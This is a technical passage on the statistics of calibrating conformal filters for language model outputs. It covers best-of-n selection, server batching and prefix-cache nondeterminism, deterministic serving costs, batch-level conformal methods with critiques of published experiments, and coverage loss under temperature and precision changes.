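Best-of-four sampling draws four responses and keeps the best. With a checker that recognizes acceptable responses, the success rate rises from 0.3 to $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$, so the output is clearly not exchangeable with raw samples. Mixing up the two can ruin a guarantee. Suppose that the program keeps the response with the lowest score, and that the analyst uses the same score for calibration. A threshold that accepts a share $F$ of raw responses accepts the best of four with probability $1-(1-F)^4$. An analyst who calibrates on a large set of best-of-four outputs sets this equal to 0.9, which gives

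$$F = 1 - 0.1^{1/4} \approx 0.44.$$

If the threshold is calibrated on best-of-four responses but the deployed system samples only once to save money, coverage falls from 90% to 44%. The opposite mistake, calibrating on raw responses and deploying best-of-four, raises coverage to 99.99%, which is safe but makes the threshold so loose that it rejects almost nothing.

The fix is to treat the whole procedure as the unit. The analyst runs it independently $n$ times and calibrates on the one output from each run. Discarded responses are part of each run's randomness, so the outputs are i.i.d., and a future output of the same procedure belongs to the same sequence. Best-of-four sampling requires 76 raw responses to produce 19 calibration items, and the 57 discarded responses cannot serve as additional items. When the program stops at the first acceptable response, that final response is the unit,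 and the score must measure something other than acceptability because every final response is acceptable.

The procedure includes any selection by the surrounding software. Hydari and Iqbal list retries, validation rules, guardrails and timeouts among the sources of variation in deployed systems. A script that discards calls after a timeout tends to remove the longest responses. If the deployed system has no such timeout, the calibration set contains fewer long responses than users will see.

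### How other requests change a response

Even with independent seeds and no selection, the server's rounding can affect the distribution from which it draws a response. A computer stores each number with a limited number of significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

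Each logit depends on many long sums, which a graphics chip computes on many cores. A server normally processes several users' requests together in a server batch (unrelated to a response batch). If there are enough requests to occupy the cores, each core can compute whole sums. If there are few, the software may split each sum between cores and then combine the partial results. The size of the server batch therefore affects the order of additions, and so the rounding and the logits. When two tokens are almost tied, this small change can reverse their order, after which the model continues a different text.

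The server is deterministic given all the requests it is processing, but its results appear random to a single user, who does not know or control what other people are sending. For the computations that generate text, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that this randomness comes from parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order. It points out that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same chip with the same data gives exactly the same result each time.

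To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens each. The completions would all have been identical on an ideal server, but there were 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions shared the same first 102 tokens, which end partway through the sentence about Feynman's birth. From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers replaced the numerical routines with ones that add numbers in the same order for every server batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

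Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern of long agreement and rapid divergence. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again at a load of six requests per second. The two responses to a request commonly began with hundreds of matching tokens, but after they first differed, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests.

Above temperature zero, a change in the logits alters the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these probabilities in January 2026. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, in server batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, on four models and four types of chip. They compared only tokens that followed identical text in all 50 runs. For about 90% of the probabilities, the highest and lowest values differed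 by less than 0.01%, but for roughly 1% the gap reached 5%. The variation grew with batch size and was similar across models and chips.

The affected probabilities were mostly those between 0.1 and 0.9. Fu and colleagues explain this by the softmax, since the logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere. At temperature 1, a small change $\delta$ in one logit changes the corresponding probability by approximately

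$$p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by about 0.001. At most positions in a typical text, one token is overwhelmingly likely, and rounding hardly affects the choice. A longer response has more positions where several continuations are plausible, so the server can affect it at more points.

### When position predicts the state of the server

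None of this necessarily violates exchangeability. Let $S_i$ be the state of the server during call $i$, including the size of the server batch and the contents of any cache. Suppose that, given the states, the responses are independent draws, the $i$-th from $p(\cdot \mid x, S_i)$. Averaging over the states gives

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_{n+1}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n+1} p(y_i \mid x, S_i)\Big].$$

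If the states are exchangeable, this expression stays the same when the responses are reordered, so the responses are exchangeable too. Server noise is then another source of randomness, like the coin toss that assigns each request to a model version. It makes the responses more varied but does not bias the rank of the new response.

Exchangeability fails when a response's position in the sequence predicts a system state, such as server batch size, that affects the response. For example, a prompt might succeed 66% of the time in large server batches and 70% of the time in small ones, though this difference is exaggerated. If each call is independently assigned to a large or small batch with equal probability, the responses are i.i.d. with a success rate of 68%. But if the analyst submits all the calibration calls at once, which creates large batches, and users' requests later arrive one by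 one, the calibration responses have a success rate of 66% and the new response has a rate of 70%.

Load that rises and falls slowly also breaks exchangeability, even if its long-run average is steady. Neighbouring calls are then more likely to share a state than distant ones, so the sequence large, large, small, small is more probable than large, small, large, small. Sending calibration calls at random moments, and at the same rate as live calls, weakens both effects. Regular differences between times of day need separate treatment. It is not possible to tell from the 80 Feynman texts whether a real server meets the condition, because the published counts omit the order in which the variants appeared.

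### Prefix caching

With prefix caching, a request's position in the sequence can affect how the server computes the response. As a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Many servers store these numbers and reuse them for later requests that begin with the same text. If an analyst sends a new prompt 20 times in a row, the server computes the keys and values for the first request and can reuse them for the other 19.

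In exact arithmetic, reusing a cached prefix would make no difference. *Request Order Matters* (2026), which studies a more aggressive form of caching, treats reuse of an identical prefix as preserving the model's exact computation. With rounding, however, the result can depend on the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab describes a server that sums over tokens in blocks of 32, so it handles 128 new tokens in four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already cached and the software processes them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. This changes the order of additions even though the tokens are the same.

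*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of the cache. The experiment used temperature zero, a fixed seed and a server batch of one, so neither sampling nor other users' requests could alter the output. In each configuration, a model completed 80 episodes of multi-turn software tool use, with about ten requests per episode. With the cache off, repeated runs gave identical tokens and token probabilities in all ten configurations, across two serving programs.

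Turning on the cache changed many episodes. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on the serving program llama.cpp, 37.4% of episodes diverged from the uncached version with 16-bit weights, averaged over ten random episode orders. With weights compressed to 4 bits, 82.5% diverged. For single mathematics questions, the rates were 3.5% with 16-bit weights and between 41.5% and 48.0% with compressed weights. Episodes diverge more often than single questions because one changed token can alter a tool call and everything that follows. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar check in which turning on the cache changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts across three model families.

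The effect of an episode's position in the sequence was clearest when the experimenters repeated a cached run on the four-bit model. When they switched off a second cache, which stores whole conversations, 79 of the 80 episodes were identical in both runs. The exception was the first episode, which started with an empty cache in the first run and leftover material in the second. With the second cache at its default setting, 31 episodes changed between runs, 16 of them in the first quarter of the sequence and three in the last. *Same Request, Different Answer* concludes that the episodes "are not exchangeable" and computes its error margins from blocks of consecutive episodes.

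Caches that reuse material from the middle of a prompt can depend more strongly on request history. They recompute only some of the stored tokens. In *Request Order Matters*, answers to the same prompts varied substantially more with request order when the system recomputed scattered tokens than when it recomputed continuous stretches aligned with documents.

These divergence rates overstate the danger for responses sampled above temperature zero. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the logits can change which token is chosen, whereas at higher temperatures it only slightly changes the tokens' probabilities. In the 16-bit model, the cache changed the gap between the top two logits by a median of 0.028. For two tied tokens at temperature 1, that changes each one's probability by about 0.007. These changes accumulate over a long response, but a first response computed afresh still comes from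 nearly the same distribution as the later ones. In 1,300 comparisons on the mathematics questions, the cache turned 13 wrong answers right and seven right answers wrong. That is consistent with no effect on accuracy, though other measures, such as length, could be more sensitive.

An analyst who controls the server can remove the dependence. If live requests will usually find their prompt in the cache, discarding the first response to each calibration prompt makes the rest more representative. If most users send a prompt that nobody has sent before, only the first of the 20 responses is representative, so it is better to clear the cache before each call or turn it off. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports a control experiment in which the cache was overwritten with a fixed text before each episode, and every episode then gave the same output in three different orders. Turning the cache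 off slows long conversations, with the average request taking 0.87 seconds without caching and 0.29 seconds with it. Where the software reports how many tokens came from the cache, as llama.cpp does, the analyst can at least record that number and check whether it varies with the response's position in the sequence.

### What deterministic serving costs and what it leaves

Servers can also fix the order of additions, so that neither the load nor the cache affects the result. This slows them down, largely because developers have not yet optimized the fixed-order routines as thoroughly as the standard ones, but also because the software can no longer split sums in whatever way is fastest. In a Thinking Machines Lab test of 1,000 short responses, vLLM took 26 seconds in its default mode, 55 seconds in a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic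 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for two versions of SGLang's deterministic mode, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. LMSYS measured the slowdown with prefix caching disabled, so the figure does not reflect how caching and deterministic mode interact.

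One user's request for deterministic output can slow down other users' requests. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole server batch had to use the slower routines, and speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in windows of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token when the two versions disagree. It checks only the requests that need determinism, and more than half of those finish without going back.

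Deterministic modes do not always produce identical logits for the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits under different server batches, different ways of dividing a long prompt, and different uses of the cache. On Llama 3.1 8B, both tested versions of vLLM's deterministic mode and one of SGLang's two matched exactly in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, all four versions produced mismatches in every category of test. Logits can differ without changing the output, so some of these mismatches would not change the text a user sees. But an analyst cannot assume that a mode tested on one model will work on another. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program and formally proved that it is deterministic, under stated assumptions about the compiler and chip. Its logits matched in every comparison on seven models, but it runs on a single chip and is slower than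 the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. The proof applies only to a fixed configuration, so it does not guarantee the same logits on different hardware or with a different numerical format.

Exchangeability does not require a deterministic server, because random variation in the server's state does no harm when it is unrelated to a response's position in the sequence. Determinism makes the choice of seeds more important. If an analyst forgets to change the seed, a deterministic server returns the same text on every call, so the repeated calls yield only one observation. On an ordinary server, rounding can make those calls diverge, which hides the fact that they share their randomness.

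## Calibrating on batches of responses

Suppose an analyst has collected the same number of responses to each of several prompts, and batch exchangeability holds. Treating every response as a separate calibration item would overstate the evidence, while keeping only one response per prompt would discard most of the data. Pang and colleagues use all the responses and compensate by setting the threshold at a slightly higher percentile. Their method requires neither correct answers nor token probabilities.

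### Scoring a response against its batch

The method uses the atypicality score described earlier, which compares vectors that a small model, the encoder, computes from the responses. The Gram matrix $G$ lists the cosine of the angle between every pair of these vectors. For three responses it might be

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Responses 1 and 2 nearly agree, and response 3 has little in common with either.

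The agreement $e_i$ of response $i$ is the length of column $i$. In a batch of $I$ responses, its atypicality score is $1 - e_i/\sqrt{I}$. Here the agreements are 1.36, 1.35 and 1.02, and the scores are 0.21, 0.22 and 0.41. Because the formula squares the cosines, two vectors that point in opposite directions count as agreeing fully.

This score depends on the whole batch, so the rank argument for a fixed score does not apply. But the method scores each response against the $I-1$ others in the same way, whatever order they come in. Reordering the responses within a batch, or the batches themselves, therefore reorders the scores in the same way, so the scores have the same symmetry as the responses. A poor encoder makes the filter less useful but does not affect its coverage. To judge a single new response, however, the system has to sample $I-1$ others to the same prompt.

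### Leaving room for the new batch

With $J$ calibration batches there are $JI$ scores. The method pools them and takes as its threshold $q$ the quantile at level

$$1 - \frac{(J+1)\alpha - 1}{J} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{J+1}{J}.$$

It accepts a new response whose score is at most $q$.

With 19 batches of 20 responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, the level is $0.9 \times 20/19 \approx 0.947$, so $q$ is the 360th smallest of the 380 scores. Counting the new batch, there are 400 scores, and a 10% error rate allows 40 of them to exceed $q$. The method allows for the worst case, in which all 20 scores in the new batch exceed $q$, so only 20 of the calibration scores can.

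An analyst who treated all 380 scores as exchangeable would use the ordinary formula, $\lceil 381 \times 0.9 \rceil = 343$, and set the threshold at the 343rd smallest score, at level 0.903. This leaves 37 calibration scores above the threshold, and coverage can fall below 90%. For example, suppose that among 20 batches of 20 responses, the only high scores are all those in batches A and B and 17 in batch C, which are higher still. The analyst picks one batch at random as the new one and calibrates on the other 19, so the batches are exchangeable. If A is the new batch, only 37 high scores remain in the calibration set, so the threshold is a low score and the rule rejects all 20 responses in A. The same happens with B. If C is the new batch, the threshold is one of the high scores from A and B, and the rule rejects the 17 responses with higher scores. No other batch loses any responses. Across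 the 20 possible choices of new batch, the rule rejects 57 of 400 responses, for a coverage of 85.75%, whereas using the 360th smallest score would keep coverage at 90% or more. A result of Lee and colleagues implies that coverage under the 343rd-score rule cannot fall below 85.75% with 19 calibration batches of 20 responses.

### Where the proof uses each kind of exchangeability

Let $A_j(\lambda)$ be the share of scores in batch $j$ that exceed $\lambda$, and let the ideal threshold $\lambda^*$ be the smallest value at which the average of $A_1, \dots, A_{J+1}$ is at most $\alpha$. The analyst cannot compute $\lambda^*$ because it depends on the whole new batch, including the response under test, but $q$ is always at least as large. By the choice of quantile, the calibration shares at $q$ add up to at most $(J+1)\alpha - 1$. The new batch adds at most 1, so the total is at most $(J+1)\alpha$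 and the average is at most $\alpha$. Since $\lambda^*$ is the smallest value that meets this condition, $q \geq \lambda^*$.

The probability of rejecting the new response, which is number $I$ in batch $J+1$, is then

$$P(R_{J+1,I} > q) = \mathbb{E}[A_{J+1}(q)] \le \mathbb{E}[A_{J+1}(\lambda^*)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=1}^{J+1} A_j(\lambda^*)\Big] \le \alpha,$$

where $R_{J+1,I}$ is its score.

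The equality on the left uses exchangeability within the new batch. Since $q$ depends only on the calibration batches, the new response is as likely to exceed $q$ as any other response to the same prompt, so its chance of rejection equals the expected share of the batch above $q$. The next step holds because lowering a threshold cannot decrease the share above it. The equality after that uses exchangeability between batches. Since $\lambda^*$ does not depend on the order of the $J+1$ batches, the expected share above $\lambda^*$ is the same for the new batch as for the others. The final bound follows from the definition of $\lambda^*$.

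Losing either symmetry can break the guarantee. Suppose that the 20th response to every prompt scores high while the other 19 score low, and that the response under test is always the 20th. The 19 calibration batches then contain 361 low scores and 19 high ones, so the threshold, the 360th smallest score, is low, and the filter rejects every new response it tests, even if the batches are exchangeable. The guarantee can also fail when the order within each batch is random but the new prompt comes from a harder source, because all its responses may score above a threshold that works for the old prompts.

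The proof adapts conformal risk control, which generalizes conformal prediction to limit an average loss. Here the loss is the share of the batch that is rejected. *Conf-Gen*, a more general framework for generative models, also builds on conformal risk control.

### More prompts or more responses

The quantile level does not depend on $I$, the number of responses per prompt. With 19 prompts and $\alpha = 0.1$, the level is 0.947 whether the analyst samples 20 or 2,000 responses to each prompt, so sampling more responses is not a substitute for adding prompts.

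The table gives the level for several numbers of prompts at a 10% error rate. It also gives Lee and colleagues' upper bound on coverage, $1-\alpha+\frac{2}{J+1}$, which holds if no two scores are equal.

| Calibration prompts | Quantile level | Upper bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 19 | 0.947 | 100% |
| 49 | 0.918 | 94% |
| 99 | 0.909 | 92% |
| 499 | 0.902 | 90.4% |

The method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ prompts to give a finite threshold, so a 5% error rate requires 19 prompts and a 1% error rate requires 99. With $J$ prompts, the level exceeds the target by $(1-\alpha)/J$, so keeping the excess below one percentage point at a 90% target requires more than 90 prompts.

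These figures are for average coverage, and coverage with a particular calibration set can be higher or lower. If all the responses to a prompt had the same score, 19 batches of 20 would contain only 19 distinct values. The threshold's long-run coverage would then vary as much as with 19 single responses, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the other 361 responses would add nothing to the calibration. The main reason to sample 20 responses per prompt is that the agreement score compares each response with others.

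### Batches of unequal size

Hierarchical conformal prediction, the method of Lee and colleagues, extends the calculation to batches of different sizes. If batch $k$ has $N_k$ scores and there are $K$ calibration batches, each score in batch $k$ gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{(K+1)N_k},$$

and the remaining weight, $1/(K+1)$, goes to a placeholder score of infinity that stands for the new batch. The threshold is the smallest value at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. With equal sizes this is the same threshold that Pang and colleagues use. The weights matter when the sizes differ. If one prompt has 200 responses and 18 others have ten each, a plain pool gives the large batch 53% of the influence on the threshold, while the weighted version gives it 5%.

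The method assumes hierarchical exchangeability, so the same rule must set the batch sizes for the calibration prompts and the new prompt. This matters for a score based on agreement, because a response that agrees with four others gets a different score from one that agrees with 199. If the calibration batches vary in size but the deployed system always samples five responses, the scores are not comparable.

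Lee and colleagues compared their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, with two alternatives from earlier work by Dunn and others, using simulated numerical data and a target of 80% coverage. With ten calibration groups of two observations each, the hierarchical method covered 85.5% of new cases on average. Pooling the groups with equal weight but no allowance for the new group covered 76.6%, and keeping one random observation per group covered 81.8%. With 50 groups of five, the three methods covered 81.3%, 79.5% and 80.5%. With ten groups, keeping one observation per group came closest to the target and gave narrower prediction intervals than the hierarchical method did, but its coverage was less consistent. The published standard errors imply that its coverage varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the hierarchical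 method.

Repeated responses also allow a stronger guarantee. Lee and colleagues' variant for repeated measurements controls what they call second-moment coverage, which penalizes error rates that are very high for some inputs and low for others. The variant requires independent responses to each prompt and produces wider prediction sets where the underlying model is poorly calibrated.

Hierarchical conformal prediction reserves a full batch's weight for the new prompt, even if the system has already observed several responses to it. Generalized hierarchical conformal prediction, by Mallick and colleagues, uses half of those early responses to help tailor the score to the new group and adds the scores of the rest to the calibration. For example, suppose 19 calibration batches have 20 responses each, and the new prompt has ten so far and a borrowed size of 20. Five responses in every batch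 go to tailoring. In the new batch, five of the other 15 scores are known and ten are not, so the weight at infinity falls from $1/20 = 0.05$ to $\frac{10}{15} \times \frac{1}{20} \approx 0.033$. This allows a less conservative threshold, but requires assuming that responses within each group are i.i.d. and that the older groups' sizes are unrelated to their contents.

### The bootstrap variant

Pang and colleagues also propose a bootstrap version, which draws $K$ scores at random with replacement from each calibration batch, pools the draws, and takes the same adjusted quantile. The coverage proof carries over if one imagines drawing $K$ scores from the new batch too. Lee and colleagues proved the same guarantee for an equivalent procedure. Earlier theory had established coverage of only $1-2\alpha$ for that procedure.

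Pang and colleagues say that bootstrapping steadies the threshold and gives unusual batches less weight, but little in the algorithm supports this. Every batch contributes the same number of draws, so an unusual batch keeps its full weight. As the number of draws grows, each score appears in proportion to its share of the batch, so the threshold approaches the one from the original scores, as Lee and colleagues point out for their equivalent procedure. With few draws, resampling adds noise.

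The experiments do not isolate the effect of bootstrapping either, because they compare the bootstrap version with ordinary split conformal prediction, not with the batch method it modifies. In the single-question experiment, the bootstrap version had slightly higher coverage and a lower average threshold on most datasets. On any one split, lowering the threshold on the same scores cannot increase the number of accepted responses. Average coverage can still be higher with a lower average threshold if the bootstrap threshold varies less between splits, because an unusually low threshold reduces coverage more than an unusually high one increases it.

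### A rule for whole batches

The threshold $q$ controls the chance of rejecting one response. A developer may care more about what is left after filtering, for instance whether the remaining answers are free of serious errors. For this, Pang and colleagues offer a rule they call conformal alignment. (An earlier method in *Conformal Alignment* (2024) has the same name but a different aim: it limits the expected share of untrustworthy outputs among those it selects.)

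The filter keeps the responses whose agreement exceeds a strictness $\tau$. On the calibration batches, where the analyst can afford reference answers or human checks, they find the lowest strictness $S_j$ at which batch $j$ has the desired property. The rule then sets

$$\hat\tau = \text{the } \lceil (1-\alpha)(J+1) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } S_1, \dots, S_J.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is the 18th smallest of 19 values or the 90th smallest of 99. In deployment, the filter needs only the agreement scores. The proof applies the ordinary rank argument to one number per batch, so it requires exchangeability between batches but not within them. For the same reason, adding responses to a batch does not increase the number of calibration items.

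The theorem requires the tested property to be monotone, meaning that a batch that passes at one strictness also passes at every higher one. In the test used by Pang and colleagues, a batch passes if the average severity of the worst share of dropped responses exceeds that of the worst share of kept responses by at least a margin $\delta$. They state without proof that this property is monotone, but a small counterexample shows that it is not always so. Let four responses, in order of increasing agreement, have severities 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and average over the worst half of each group, rounding up. Dropping the first response gives a gap of $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$, while dropping the first three gives $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. For any positive $\delta$ up to 0.45, the batch therefore passes at the lower strictness and fails at the higher one.

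Some batches may never pass, because filtering cannot create a gap if every answer to a question is equally wrong. The algorithm sets $S_j = 1$ for such a batch. If two or more of 19 batches are like this, it returns $\hat\tau = 1$, where those batches still fail, so the claimed guarantee does not hold. A property such as "no kept response has a severity above 0.5" avoids both problems. Stricter filtering can only help a batch satisfy it, and an empty selection satisfies it automatically, though a filter that shows nothing may be of little use.

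### The experiments

Pang and colleagues tested the methods on four sets of questions. ASQA and AmbigQA questions are ambiguous, HotpotQA questions require combining facts, and NQ-Open questions have short factual answers. They also ran AmbigQA at a high temperature and NQ-Open with a different model. The high-temperature run had 40 questions, and the others had 60 each. All the pools mixed model answers with noise generated by a program.

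In the second experiment they held out each question in turn and calibrated on the others with the bootstrap method. The table shows average coverage over five error rates, with an average target of 95%. (For the high-temperature run the paper prints a target of 87.5%, apparently by mistake, since its reported gap matches 95%.)

| Run | Model | Temperature | Answers per question | Noise | Coverage |
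|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3 | 150 | 25% | 95.53% |
| AmbigQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 150 | 25% | 95.55% |
| AmbigQA, high temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 150 | 25% | 95.79% |
| HotpotQA | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.2 | 100 | 40% | 95.11% |
| NQ-Open | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 16 | 33% | 88.98% |
| NQ-Open, other model | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 16 | 33% | 92.88% |

The filter also improved accuracy, which the experimenters measured by comparing the opening of each answer with reference answers. The median improvement was positive in every run and largest on NQ-Open, at 0.209 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many of the bad answers were gibberish or off-topic, which makes them easier to detect than plausible errors. High coverage also limits how much a filter can remove. A third of each NQ-Open pool was noise, but the filter rejected only 11% of the answers on average, so more than a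 fifth of the answers it accepted must have been noise.

Pang and colleagues report that the rule met its statistical target in the third experiment, which used whole batches. They tabulate the improvements in accuracy but not the share of batches that passed, so the numbers do not show how often the guarantee held.

### Why NQ-Open fell short

Pang and colleagues attribute the six-point shortfall to small pools with little variety, which make scores nearly equal and quantiles coarse. They suggest using larger or more varied pools but report no run that tests this. Both NQ-Open runs used 16 answers per question at a temperature of 0.1, whereas every other run used at least 100 answers at a temperature of at least 0.7, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of pool size from that of variety.

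Ties cannot cause a coverage shortfall in the algorithm the theorem applies to. The algorithm accepts every score that is at most $q$, so ties with the threshold can only raise coverage. Coarse quantiles cannot cause a shortfall either, because the quantile is defined by rounding up.

The proof gives a stronger reason to doubt the explanation. Hold out each of the $J+1$ questions in turn, and let $q_{-j}$ be the threshold computed without question $j$. The ideal threshold $\lambda^*$ depends on all the questions together, so it is the same in every round, and $q_{-j} \ge \lambda^*$ each time. Hence

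$$\frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=1}^{J+1} A_j(q_{-j}) \le \frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=1}^{J+1} A_j(\lambda^*) \le \alpha.$$

This inequality is deterministic, so without bootstrapping, the batch method's coverage averaged over all held-out questions cannot fall below the target on any data. The paper lists 40 rounds for its third experiment. If the second also held out only 40 of the 60 questions, the average could drop to 92.5% at worst, still well above 88.98%. With bootstrapping, the inequality holds on average over the random draws, so a shortfall of six points would require either very few draws or a very unlikely set of them.

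The most likely explanation is that the experiment used a different algorithm from the one the theorem covers, but this is an inference. The appendix specifies pooling the bootstrapped scores and taking one adjusted quantile. The experiment's description instead has a $(1-\alpha)$-quantile taken from each batch's bootstrapped scores, with those quantiles then pooled into one threshold. However, the paper also states that all methods ran exactly as specified.

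The missing adjustment alone would not account for the result. A bound from Lee and colleagues implies that omitting it lowers coverage by at most $(1-\alpha)/(J+1)$, or about 1.6 percentage points with 60 questions. Combining quantiles could lower coverage far more. If all the scores are 0.1 in half the batches and 0.5 in the other half, the batch quantiles average 0.3, and a threshold of 0.3 rejects every response in half the batches. The correct pooled quantile is 0.5, which rejects none. The paper does not specify whether the quantiles were averaged or combined in some other way.

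Such a procedure could also explain why small pools did worse. With 16 scores, the 95% quantile is the largest one, and a bootstrap sample of 16 misses the largest score with probability $(15/16)^{16} \approx 0.36$, so the quantile tends to be too low. With 150 scores, several lie above the 95% quantile, and resampling can shift it up or down. Ties could also matter if the program kept only responses strictly better than the threshold, as the rule for whole batches does. The paper does not say which of these happened, but none would be a failure of exchangeability.

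### What holding out questions cannot test

The second experiment averages over all the held-out questions, which makes the batches exchangeable by construction. Because the inequality above holds for any data, a correct program will reach its target even on data that are not exchangeable in time. A result below the target would therefore indicate a problem in the procedure, but reaching the target provides almost no evidence about future prompts. Pang and colleagues nevertheless describe the experiment as imitating real-world deployment and conclude that a threshold from past questions carries over to unseen ones.

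Suppose scores rise steadily over 20 weeks, so that every response in week 1 scores 1, every response in week 2 scores 2, and so on. If we hold out each week in turn and calibrate on the other 19, the filter rejects only weeks 19 and 20, so measured coverage is exactly 90%. Every response in week 21 scores 21, but no threshold from the first 20 weeks can exceed 20, so the filter rejects them all.

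## When the model or its settings change between calibration and use

Scores can drift even if the prompts never change, because scores also depend on the model and its settings. A developer might lower the temperature, a provider might store the model at lower precision to save memory, or an update might replace the model. Exchangeable scores all have the same distribution, so a change that alters the distribution between calibration and use breaks exchangeability.

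### How temperature changes a score

In multiple-choice tests, a common score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose a question has four options with logits 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the correct answer is one of those at 0. Its score at temperature $T$ is

$$1 - \frac{1}{e^{2/T} + 3},$$

which is 0.825 at temperature 2 and 0.983 at temperature 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 therefore keeps the correct answer in the set at the higher temperature and drops it at the lower one, although the prompt, the model and the logits are the same.

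If the correct answer is instead the model's top-ranked option, with logit 2, its score falls from 0.525 to 0.052 as the temperature drops from 2 to 0.5. Lowering the temperature pushes the scores apart, and the effect on coverage depends on how often the top-ranked option is correct. Suppose every question has these logits and the top-ranked option is correct 70% of the time. At temperature 2, 70% of the calibration scores are 0.525 and 30% are 0.825, so a large calibration set gives a 90% threshold of 0.825. At temperature 0.5, the correct answers to the other 30% of questions score 0.983, which is above the threshold, so coverage drops to 70%.

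If a model's top answer is correct more than 90% of the time, the error can go the other way. The 90% threshold then lies among the scores of correct top answers. These scores shrink as the temperature falls, so a threshold calibrated at a high temperature is too loose at a low one.

### Coverage under mismatched settings

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this effect on eight small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 inference configurations, combining three numerical formats (16-bit numbers, 8-bit integers and nf4, a 4-bit format) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). The trained model, prompt template and candidate answers stayed the same across configurations.

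The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions with up to ten options), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) and MobileActions (choosing functions on a phone). The calibration sets contained between 2,500 and 8,000 questions, enough to keep chance variation in the threshold small. The target was 90% coverage, and every result is an average over three random splits of the data.

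In the main experiment, the deployed model always used nf4 at temperature 0.5. Calibration used either the same configuration or one of the 11 others. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models. Its last column averages each model's coverage over the 11 mismatched calibrations and gives the range across models.

| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst | Range across models |
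|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 | 0.583–0.678 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.759–0.866 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 | 0.795–0.946 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.870–0.939 |

On MMLU-Pro, a method with a target miss rate of 10% missed the correct answer 36% of the time on average when the calibration settings didn't match those in use, and 49% of the time with the worst choice of calibration settings. The answer sets contained about 4.0 options on average with mismatched settings, compared with 7.1 with matched ones. The model would therefore have appeared more certain, and an analyst without the correct answers could easily mistake the failure for an improvement.

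The effect was much smaller on MobileActions, but coverage still fell below 90% for six of the eight models with the worst calibration settings. Results on DBpedia-14 varied most between models. Average mismatched coverage there was 79.5% for Qwen2.5 3B and 94.6% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Doula and Mühlhäuser do not offer a theory to predict which models will be affected, but their tables fit the mechanism described above. When matched sets contain fewer than one answer on average, some sets must be empty, which suggests that the threshold is rejecting some of the model's top answers. Six of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark fit this description, and average mismatched coverage was above 90% in five of them. In the other 26, matched sets contained more than one answer on average, and average mismatched coverage was always below 90%. This pattern is a useful clue, but it comes from only one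 deployment configuration and may not hold in others.

Temperature probably caused most of the damage in the main experiment. Nine of the 11 mismatched calibrations used a different temperature, and only two differed in precision alone. Doula and Mühlhäuser also averaged over all three deployment formats at temperature 0.5, which changed the MMLU-Pro result only slightly, from 0.639 to 0.648. The calibration temperatures still varied, so this average does not isolate the effect of precision, although they present it as a test of precision alone.

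Precision clearly mattered in some cases. For Qwen2.5 3B on DBpedia-14, mismatched coverage averaged 0.795 with nf4 and 0.861 across all three formats, which implies an average of about 0.894 for the other two.

When the deployed model used nf4 and results were averaged over all four deployment temperatures, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro rose to 0.842, and the worst-case figures on DBpedia-14 ranged from 0.220 to 0.890 depending on the model. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no consistent ranking of configurations from safe to risky. Two other common conformal scores showed the same general pattern.

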